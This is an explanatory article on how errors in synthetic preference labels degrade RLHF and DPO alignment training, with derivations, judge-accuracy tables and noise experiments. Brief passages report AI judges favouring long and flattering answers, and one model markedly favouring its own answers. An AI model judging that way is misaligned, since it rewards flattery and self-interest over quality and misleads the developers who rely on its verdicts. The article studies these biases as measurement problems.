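# How the accuracy of synthetic preference labels affects alignment training

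## Preference training and the labels it learns from

Preference training is a late stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as better. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write responses like the better one. Developers rely on this stage to make assistants helpful and to keep them from giving harmful answers, so it is one of the main tools of alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act as people intend.

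People supplied the labels at first, but other models now supply many of them because human labelling is slow and expensive. Both kinds of labeller make mistakes, and they commonly disagree with the trusted answer on a fifth to a third of pairs. The model being trained (the student) still tends to improve despite these errors, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on accuracy.

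### From one preference pair to a parameter update

A preference pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ consists of a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. For example, the prompt might be a Reddit post about a quarrel with a landlord and an instruction to summarise it. A model writes two summaries, and a labeller picks the one that covers the quarrel and how it ended over the one that leaves out the ending.

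Learning from that choice takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

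The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. So the model already allows for some choices that go against the scores, mostly when the two scores are close.

The older way to use this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

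$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The loss is small when the reward model scores the labelled winners well above the losers.

In the second stage the student writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the student to pursue this objective:

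$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The student is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ in answer to $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before preference training. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the student's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so without the penalty the student can find odd responses that score well but read badly, a problem called overoptimisation.

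Running two or three large models at once is costly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The trick is that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution: the best student multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Read backwards, this means that a student's own probabilities imply a reward,

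$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the leftover term cancels. Putting the implied reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

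Call the quantity inside $\sigma$ the margin, $m$. One step of training on the landlord pair moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The step pushes the full summary up and the truncated one down, with a force of $\sigma(-m)$. At the outset student and reference model are identical, so $m=0$ and the force is 0.5. Suppose that later the student is about 7 times likelier than the reference model to write the full summary and about 20 times less likely to write the truncated one. With $\beta = 0.5$ the margin is then roughly 2.5, the force has dropped to 0.08, and the pair has almost stopped mattering.

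The label affects this calculation only by determining which response is $y_w$. The proof of DPO's near-optimality assumes plentiful data in which every pair is labeled correctly (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*), but real data include mislabeled pairs.

### Where synthetic labels come from

The most common source of synthetic labels is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, both responses and some instructions, then picks the better response. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version of the idea, includes written principles in the instructions. A prompted judge needs no special training, but its choice can depend on how the responses are presented. In an audit for *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to a user's state, a GPT judge reversed its choice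 on 16.7% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped.

A reward model can also label preference pairs. It scores each response separately and prefers the one with the higher score, so the order of the responses doesn't affect the label. However, the model is itself trained on labelled pairs, and its mistakes come partly from errors in those labels.

Tao and Li labelled preference data with a small model trained on a limited stock of human labels. They took about 100,000 training pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data (dialogues in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless reply) and split them in two. On the labelled part, they used DPO to train OPT-125M, whose 125 million parameters make it tiny by current standards. On the other part, they hid the human labels, computed the small model's implied reward for each response, and labelled the response with the higher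 reward as preferred. They then trained a larger student model on those labels. They varied the human-labelled share from a sixteenth of the data to a half.

The crudest way to label preferences is to apply a fixed rule that ignores the text of the responses. One such rule is to always prefer a large model's response to a small model's response to the same prompt. Another is to always prefer a human-written demonstration to the latest output of the model being trained. These rules cost nothing per label, but the label is wrong whenever the small model or the model being trained writes the better response.

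*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists further variants, including student models that score their own outputs and train on the result over several rounds. It notes that judges tend to favour long and flattering answers, and that self-training schemes often stall or get worse.

### Label accuracy and the shortage of ground truth

Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which a labeller agrees with the ground truth. For $N$ pairs with true labels $y_i$ and the labeller's choices $\hat{y}_i$,

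$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad \eta = 1 - \mathrm{Acc}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The flip rate $\eta$ is the share of pairs labelled the wrong way round. Since there are only two options, a coin toss scores 50%, and 75% accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfection.

A judge's measured accuracy depends on how the test is run and scored. In the experiments of *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026), each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a missing or unreadable verdict counted as an error. The choice of pairs affects measured accuracy more. One of the paper's four test sets, UltraFeedback, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with the lowest-rated, which is much easier to judge than a pair of middling responses.

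Measuring the accuracy of synthetic labels requires true labels to compare them with, and these are scarce. Frankel and colleagues describe human annotation as expensive, slow and full of disagreement between annotators. They study the situation most developers face, in which a few trusted labels are available alongside many more synthetic ones. True labels are even harder to get when the task requires expertise. Only a clinician can say which of two answers to a clinical question is sounder, and clinicians have limited time for labelling. On some tasks, nobody can check the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, give the example of research on risks from future AI systems, where the events that would settle a question have not happened. They instead use the judgement of experienced researchers as the ground truth, and look for cases where those researchers agree.

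Even that substitute required about 90 hours of expert time to produce 92 usable pairs. Four researchers assessed the proposals for 45 prompts. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion.

### How often labellers are wrong

Gao and colleagues collected the disagreement rates that other researchers had published up to early 2024. Those rates are now dated, but they shaped the experiments that followed.

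| Labeller | Material | Disagreement with the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judge | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judge | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22% |
| AI judge | Chatbot Arena (users' own questions) | 22–36% |
| AI judge | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | about 28–30% |
| AI judge | Meta's helpfulness and safety dialogues | 41–42% |
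| Reward model | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward model | WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 35% |
| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety dialogues | 36–37% |

The material moves these figures at least as much as the kind of labeller does. On MT-Bench, AI judges and people overlap almost entirely.

Newer labellers are much more accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones. *R3* (2025) introduced a family of reward models and compared them with existing ones on RewardBench, a standard test whose "Chat" section contains pairs with obvious differences and whose "Chat Hard" section contains pairs designed to mislead. Qwen3-14B, an open model of moderate size used as a judge, scored 93.6% on Chat and 78.5% on Chat Hard. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.3% and 60.1%. Prometheus-7B-v2.0, which was built for judging, scored 90.2% on Chat but 45.6%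 on Chat Hard, slightly worse than guessing. Training Qwen2.5-7B as an R3 model helped more on the hard pairs, raising its score by almost 14 points on Chat Hard and 5 on Chat.

Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor with new human prompts, than on the original *RewardBench*. Part of the drop is due to the format, since most items require choosing the best of four responses and random guessing scores 25%. For the same reason, the scores do not convert directly into flip rates for pairs.

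Specialist material is even harder to judge. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had frontier models repeat blind head-to-head comparisons that medical specialists had already made. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which clinical tool was best but differed significantly on the order of the rest. They also judged the wins to be more lopsided than the specialists did. GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the experts' (a Kendall's tau of −0.2, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 is the reverse).

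TASTE is a difficult test for preference judges. It has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match these labels 77% of the time. Of the models they tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 did best at 60%, and the rest ranged down to about 41%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of agentic work.

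With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Some of the shortfall comes from the set-up. When Baig and colleagues removed the question that had prompted the proposals, models gained 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, apparently because they had been rewarding proposals for sticking to the question rather than for the quality of the research. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The timetable supports this objection for the people, who had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

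### When a disagreement is not a mistake

Most of the percentages above are rates of disagreement with someone's label, which can itself be wrong. If human labels are wrong on 25% of pairs and a model's on 15%, and the mistakes are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 67.5\%$ of pairs. The model would then appear to have a flip rate of 32.5%, more than double its real rate. Even a flawless labeller would appear to be wrong on 25% of pairs.

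Tao and Li found that when their small labeller contradicted the human choice, its pick was the better response in nearly half the cases. This does not mean the small model is a better judge than the crowd workers, since choosing at random would give a similar result on pairs too close to call. They also found that both the small model and GPT-4 wavered mainly where the two responses differed little in quality, so many disagreements probably fall on pairs with no firm answer.

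Human raters agree more on some questions than on others. PresenceBench had two people judge the same fifth of its pairs and measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree. It was 0.959 on whether a response was correct and 0.551 on which response was better. Agreement was lower still among the safety researchers in TASTE, whose preferences before discussion matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Keeping only the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion raised this to 68%. Some of the original disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some came from raters misreading the proposal. No judge, however able, could have scored well against the unfiltered labels.

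### Measuring what the student gains

Win rate is the most widely used measure of benefit. Gao and colleagues have the trained student and its starting version answer the same unseen prompts, and count how often the trained one does better:

$$w = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{test}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{test}}} \mathbb{1}\big[r^*(x, y_{\pi_\theta}) > r^*(x, y_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}})\big]$$

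$\mathcal{X}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the set of test prompts, and $r^*$ is the score from whatever serves as ground truth. The meaning of a 50% win rate depends on the opponent. Here it means that training achieved nothing. Tao and Li instead compared a student trained on synthetic labels with one trained on human labels, using GPT-4 as the judge, so a result near 50% meant that the cheaper synthetic labels had worked as well as the human ones. They used 100 prompts, too few to detect a difference much smaller than 10 points.

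A win rate ignores how large each win is, so a student that is slightly better everywhere looks the same as one that is far better everywhere. It also depends on the judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of comparisons across model providers, found that the ranking changed when a different judge was used.

Gold reward is the average score that a gold reward model, a large one treated as the truth, gives to the student's responses. It measures the size of an improvement, and it lets experimenters set the rate of label errors themselves. Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model, generated labels from it, flipped a chosen share of them, and then graded a 770-million-parameter student with the same gold model. But the gold model learned from human preference pairs and has its own quirks, and a student that picks up those quirks scores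 higher without writing anything a person would like better. Tao and Li got consistent results when they repeated their measurements with other gold models, which is some evidence that the quirks of one model did not produce them. The units are also arbitrary, so a gain of 0.5 under one gold model cannot be compared with a gain of 0.5 under another.

Held-out preference accuracy can be measured without generating text. The experimenter sets aside some labelled pairs and, after training, checks how often the reward model, or the implied reward of a DPO student, ranks the labelled winner first. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but errors in the held-out labels distort the score. By the arithmetic above, a perfect model would score only 75% on a test set with a quarter of its labels reversed. The measure also tests how well a model ranks finished responses, while users care about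 the responses a student writes. For reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with results when the reward model picks the best of several samples or guides reinforcement learning. That correlation is across many models, so a particular labeller may still rank responses well but train a student poorly.

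## What a wrong label does to the training signal

Students can learn from labels that are wrong on a fifth to a third of pairs because random errors partly cancel out. If the errors don't depend on the content of the responses, the labels still favor the better response more often than not, and training improves the student on average. But the errors make every preference look weaker than it is, so the student needs more pairs to learn it. They also make a DPO student write bad responses more often, and with long training it starts to learn the individual mistakes.

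### How flips shrink a preference

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a labeller then reverses their choice with probability $\eta$. The final label favours A either because people chose A and the choice survived, which has probability $p(1-\eta)$, or because they chose B and the labeller reversed it, which has probability $(1-p)\eta$. The total is

$$q = p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\eta = p + (1-2p)\eta$$

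Subtracting one half from both sides gives A's lead over a coin toss:

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels at random multiplies the better response's lead by $1-2\eta$. The better response stays ahead as long as $\eta$ is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the worse response comes out ahead. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) and *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both base their theory on this model of errors. Liang and colleagues point out that it also covers a labeller that errs more often in favour of one position, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

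If $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.2$, then $q = 0.74$. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds are the gap between the two responses' scores, so this gap is what a reward model or a DPO student tries to learn. A flip rate of 20% shrinks large gaps much more than small ones:

| True chance that A wins | True score gap | Chance with 20% flips | Apparent score gap | Share of the gap left |
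|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 29% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.799 | 1.38 | 20% |

Even a response that everyone prefers is labeled as the worse one 20% of the time, so the apparent gap between two responses cannot exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. As a result, a clearly worse response and a terrible one look almost equally bad.

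### The cost in extra pairs

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The average of $n$ independent labels has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. If $p = 0.6$, A's lead over an even split is 0.1, and 100 labels make that lead twice the standard error. With 20% of labels flipped, the lead falls to 0.06, and reaching the same ratio takes 278 labels. The number needed grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate.

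Real datasets almost never have 100 labels on one pair, so the student instead combines evidence from pairs that share a feature, such as those in which one summary leaves out the ending. The last two columns below show roughly how often most labels in such a group favour the better response, again with $p = 0.6$.

| Flip rate | Lead left | Labels needed | Right majority, 25 labels | Right majority, 400 labels |
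|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1× | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× | 79% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× | 73% | 99% |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3× | 66% | 95% |
| 40% | 20% | 25× | 58% | 79% |
| 45% | 10% | 100× | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 0% | no number is enough | 50% | 50% |

A developer can use the multiplier to roughly weigh price against accuracy. Pairs with 30% of labels flipped are better value than pairs with 20% flipped only if they cost less than about 44% as much, including the cost of generating the responses.

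Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same multiplier for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate $\eta$. The trained student's reward falls short of the best possible student's by an amount at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Keeping the same limit therefore requires $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs as it would with no flipped labels. The proof assumes a simplified student, in which only the last layer learns, and a starting model whose responses are varied enough to reveal what people prefer.

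### When extra errors start to matter

In theory, accuracy falls steadily as the flip rate rises when labels are scarce, but stays nearly flat and then drops steeply when they are plentiful. With 25 labels in a pool, the decline is almost linear, while with 400, accuracy hardly changes until 20% of the labels are flipped.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for DPO and two related methods. They assume that the prompts form two clusters in the student's internal representation, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained student ranks new pairs almost perfectly as long as the flip rate stays below one half by at least

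$$C\left(1+\frac{2}{\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $N$ is the number of pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tightly packed each cluster is. More pairs or tighter clusters make this gap smaller. Near $\eta = 0.5$ the error rate climbs roughly linearly to one half. With looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\eta)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Much the same holds when the errors fall mainly on close calls, as they probably do with real labellers.

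To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's collections of statements that probe a model's personality, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on statements about making acausal trades, where the two clusters were 18.3 units apart, than on statements about removing safety precautions, where they were 5.1 apart. The tolerable flip rate also depended on the model. On the safety statements, the clusters were 7.2 apart for an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which tolerated more flips, and 3.3 apart for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which tolerated fewer.

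The theory covers a much simpler setting than writing text, since every response is one of the same two tokens. The only outcome measured is whether the student ranks pairs correctly. The predictions also all assume that labelling errors are independent of one another and of the content. If a judge always favours longer responses, its errors share that bias, and more data teaches the student that bias more firmly.

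### The same ranking but a different student

A loss is noise-tolerant if its best solution is the same with and without random flips. Liang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss is not. Let $P$ be the probability that A beats B according to the student's implied rewards. Averaged over noisy labels, the DPO loss on this pair is

$$-q\log P - (1-q)\log(1-P)$$

The loss is lowest at $P = q$, where its derivative with respect to $P$ is zero. A DPO student with unlimited data and perfect training therefore learns the shrunken probability $q = p + (1-2p)\eta$, which differs from the true probability $p$ by $2\eta\,|p - \tfrac12|$. In the running example, it learns 0.74 when the true probability is 0.9.

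This student still ranks A above B, as it would with perfect labels, but it writes B more often. A DPO student whose implied reward gap is $g$ multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{g/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference model writes A and B equally often, perfect labels would make the student's odds of writing A rather than B 81 to 1, so it would write B about 1.2% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, the odds are only 8.1 to 1, and it writes B 11% of the time. If B is a terrible response that people would choose once in a thousand comparisons, its share rises from about one in a million to 6%. Held-out preference accuracy would not detect these changes because it depends only on the ranking.

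A smaller $\beta$ can offset much of the shrinkage. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in favour of A are about 35,000 to 1 even with the flips, although the student can then drift further from the reference model in other ways. The theorem treats each pair separately. When a prompt has three or more responses, there is generally no single set of scores that reproduces all the shrunken probabilities, so DPO finds the closest fit.

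A simulation by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measures how wrong labels affect the ranking and the strength of preferences separately. Preferences in the simulation depend on a vector whose direction determines the ranking and whose length determines their strength. The researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of labels at random. Correcting for the flip rate cut DPO's average error in the whole vector from 0.632 to 0.406, but the error in its direction stayed at 0.383, compared with 0.150 for a fit to the correct labels. The correction therefore improved the estimated strength of the preferences but not the ranking. With random flips, ranking errors come from having too few pairs, which rescaling the loss cannot fix.

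The same limit appears in a real language model. Luo and colleagues trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 pairs, some with flipped labels, and compared its responses with those of a student trained on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% meant no loss. Plain DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Correcting for the known flip rate raised these scores to 49.4% and 40.0%, but the loss at the higher rate was still sizeable.

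### Why long training fits the wrong labels

DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin in favour of the response labelled as preferred. This weight is the same for every pair at the start of training. If 20% of the labels are flipped, correctly labelled pairs therefore outweigh mislabelled ones by four to one at first, and the student learns the right preference.

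Suppose the model has learned to prefer full summaries to truncated ones by a margin of 2.5. A correctly labelled pair then exerts a force of 0.08 on the margin. On a mislabelled pair the margin is $-2.5$ and the force is 0.92, about 12 times as large. If one pair in five is mislabelled, the mislabelled pairs together exert about three times as much force as the correctly labelled ones. The two forces balance at a margin of 1.39, which is also the limit that flipped labels place on the apparent score gap.

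Giving the most weight to pairs that the student gets "wrong" can amplify errors in the labels, as Liang and colleagues observe. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, because the student has yet to learn those pairs.

If the student saw an endless supply of new pairs, it would stay near the balance point. A real dataset is finite, and developers often train on it more than once. The student can then lower its loss further by memorising details of particular pairs, such as a name in one of the posts, and reversing its preference only for those pairs. Mislabelled pairs have the largest forces, so memorising them lowers the loss most. The memorised details don't help on new prompts, and the parameter changes that store them can make the student's other responses worse.

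Research on ordinary classifiers describes the same sequence. Correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training and mislabelled ones dominate it later, and accuracy on new data peaks before accuracy on the training data does. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) derives this sequence from the gradient of the usual classification loss, and *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) tracks it during training.

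The order is not universal, however. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic problems memorised the wrong labels faster than the right ones under three different optimisers. They got much better on new problems only long after they had fitted the whole training set. This is a weak reason to train longer on noisy preferences, because arithmetic has an exact rule that the model can eventually discover and most preference data do not.

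Evidence from preference training mostly favours stopping early. Liang and colleagues trained student models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with the reference summaries. With no added label flips, the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama-2-7B rose from 49.0% after one pass through the data to 53.6% after two. With 20% of labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, and Mistral-7B's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. They used 500 test prompts, so Llama's drop could be chance, but Mistral's is probably real.

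Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them with flipped labels, and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. The average score was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from 600 onwards, while a model trained on clean labels stayed at 0.99. With 16 pairs per step, the low point came after 6,400 pairs, before the model had finished its first pass through the dataset. The dip is hard to interpret, but the model had had little chance to memorise individual pairs by then, so it looks more like instability caused by labels that were barely better than chance.

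It would help if the student could recognise a wrong label and ignore it. But when a student disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, the student may not have learned the point yet, or the pair may be one on which people genuinely differ. Luo and colleagues calculate how much this last possibility matters. Imagine a detector that knows the true score gap $d$ of every pair and has to say which labels were flipped, when half of them were. With one label per pair, its error rate cannot be lower than

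$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

which is 10% for a pair that people would decide 90 to 10, and 40% for one they would decide 60 to 40.

Partway through training, a high DPO loss is a weak sign that a pair is mislabelled, because the student's probabilities are still far from their final values. Liang and colleagues show that when 30% of labels are flipped and people split 60 to 40 on the pairs, those probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before a mislabelled pair is sure to have a higher DPO loss than a correctly labelled one. In their summarisation experiment, only about 34% of the pairs in the top fifth by DPO loss had flipped labels.

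Margins become more informative as training goes on. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) used them to estimate which labels were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, the method eventually rated a flipped pair as more likely to be mislabeled than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It starts with plain DPO and then acts mainly on confident estimates. Removing both precautions lowered its average win rate against plain DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%, so correcting labels too early eliminated the benefit.

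## How the benefit of training falls as labels get worse

To measure how wrong labels affect training, researchers swap the winner and loser in a chosen share of preference pairs, train a student on the altered pairs, and compare it with a student trained on the originals. Students get worse as the flip rate rises, but they usually still perform better than before training, even with 40% of labels flipped. With 20% flipped, some students kept nearly all of their improvement and others kept only half, so the experiments do not support any single safe flip rate.

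### An early curve from 0% to 50%

The most complete curve, also one of the oldest, comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues. They used one gold reward model, T5-XXL, both to label the pairs and to grade the student, T5-Large. They first trained the student to imitate good answers, using 117,000 reference summaries of Reddit posts for one task and the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues for the other. The student then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers randomly grouped them into four pairs. The gold model picked the better response in each pair, and a noise generator corrupted some of the picks before DPO training. They repeated each run with 5 to 10 random seeds.

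They used three noise generators:

- The random generator reverses every label with the same probability.
- The stochastic generator prefers the better response with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l))/\gamma\big)$, where $r^*$ is the gold score and a higher temperature $\gamma$ produces more errors.
- The Gaussian generator adds a normally distributed error to each response's gold score and then prefers the response with the higher total.

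The last two generators make most of their mistakes on pairs with similar scores. For summaries, at a temperature of 0.9, the stochastic generator flips 20% of labels overall. It flips 44% of pairs with a score gap of 0.2, but only 3% of pairs with a gap of 3.

At a temperature of 1, the stochastic generator is the Bradley–Terry model. The settings that Gao and colleagues list imply that a labeller who followed this model exactly would contradict the gold scores on slightly more than 20% of the summary pairs and almost 30% of the dialogue pairs. If the gold scores are on the right scale, the middle of the range that Gao and colleagues tested therefore corresponds to ordinary human inconsistency.

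Win rates fell as the flip rate rose, on both tasks and with all three generators. Raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, and by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were. Training still helped at a 45% flip rate, where the student won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model, but at 50% it made the model worse.

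Labels that are 50% accurate harm the student even though they favour neither response overall. Any finite set of random labels pushes the student in some random direction, and most random changes to a trained model make its writing worse. The scoring may also contribute to the measured harm, since the win rate formula counts an exact tie as a loss.

At a given flip rate, the three generators did similar damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of errors matters and the type does not. Their evidence supports this only for errors unrelated to style, because none of the generators favours, say, longer responses.

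### Regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a developer could limit the damage without better labels. They first tried a stronger KL penalty, which did not help. On summaries it sometimes lowered the win rate further, probably because a larger $\beta$ makes the student respond even less to score gaps that the flips have already shrunk.

Raising the dropout rate significantly reduced the win rate. Dropout disables random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder to memorise individual examples. If memorised errors had been the main problem, more dropout should have helped, so the weak signal probably harmed the students' performance more than overfitting did.

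Filtering worked better. For each pair, Gao and colleagues computed the Bradley–Terry probability of the response the gold model preferred, and discarded the pair if that probability was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, removed more than half of the data. Students trained on the remaining pairs still performed better under stochastic and Gaussian noise at every flip rate tested. A threshold of 0.99 left too few pairs, and performance dropped.

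The filter did not help against uniform flips. Clear pairs were as likely to be mislabelled as close ones, so discarding the close ones left less data with the same flip rate.

No developer could run this filter as described, because it relies on the gold reward model. Anyone who had that model could correct every label instead. The result is better read as a best case for filters that estimate the quality gap by other means, such as agreement among several reward models.

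### Curves from other students

Later experiments mostly confirm that students tolerate random flips, but they disagree about how well.

Label errors reduced the benefit of training least in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). The student, a small Google model called PaLM 2-XS, learned to write step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. Each of about 60,000 training pairs contained a human-written plan and one from the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L also labelled the pairs and judged the student's plans against its own. The student won 47.7% of these comparisons before DPO and 83.2% after DPO on unaltered labels. Its win rate was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. With 861 test prompts and one run per setting, only the drop from 83.2% to 79.6% is clearly larger than chance.

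Student models in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) lost more. On one dataset, DPO gave Llama-3.2-3B a win rate of 85.4% against its starting version with no added label flips, 80.4% with 20% and 69.8% with 40%. On another, the figures were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%. As added flips rose from zero to 40%, a second small model's win rate fell from 75.4% to 58.2% on the first dataset and from 73.9% to 54.5% on the second. In all four cases, the win rate fell more between 20% and 40% than between zero and 20%, although the difference was sometimes small.

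*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) has the most reliable averages, with ten seeds per setting. DPO's win rate fell gradually and almost linearly on two datasets as more labels were flipped. On Anthropic's dialogues, it was 84.5% with no added flips, 81.8% with 20%, 81.5% with 30% and 79.6% with 40%. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with responses scored by GPT-4, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5% over the same range.

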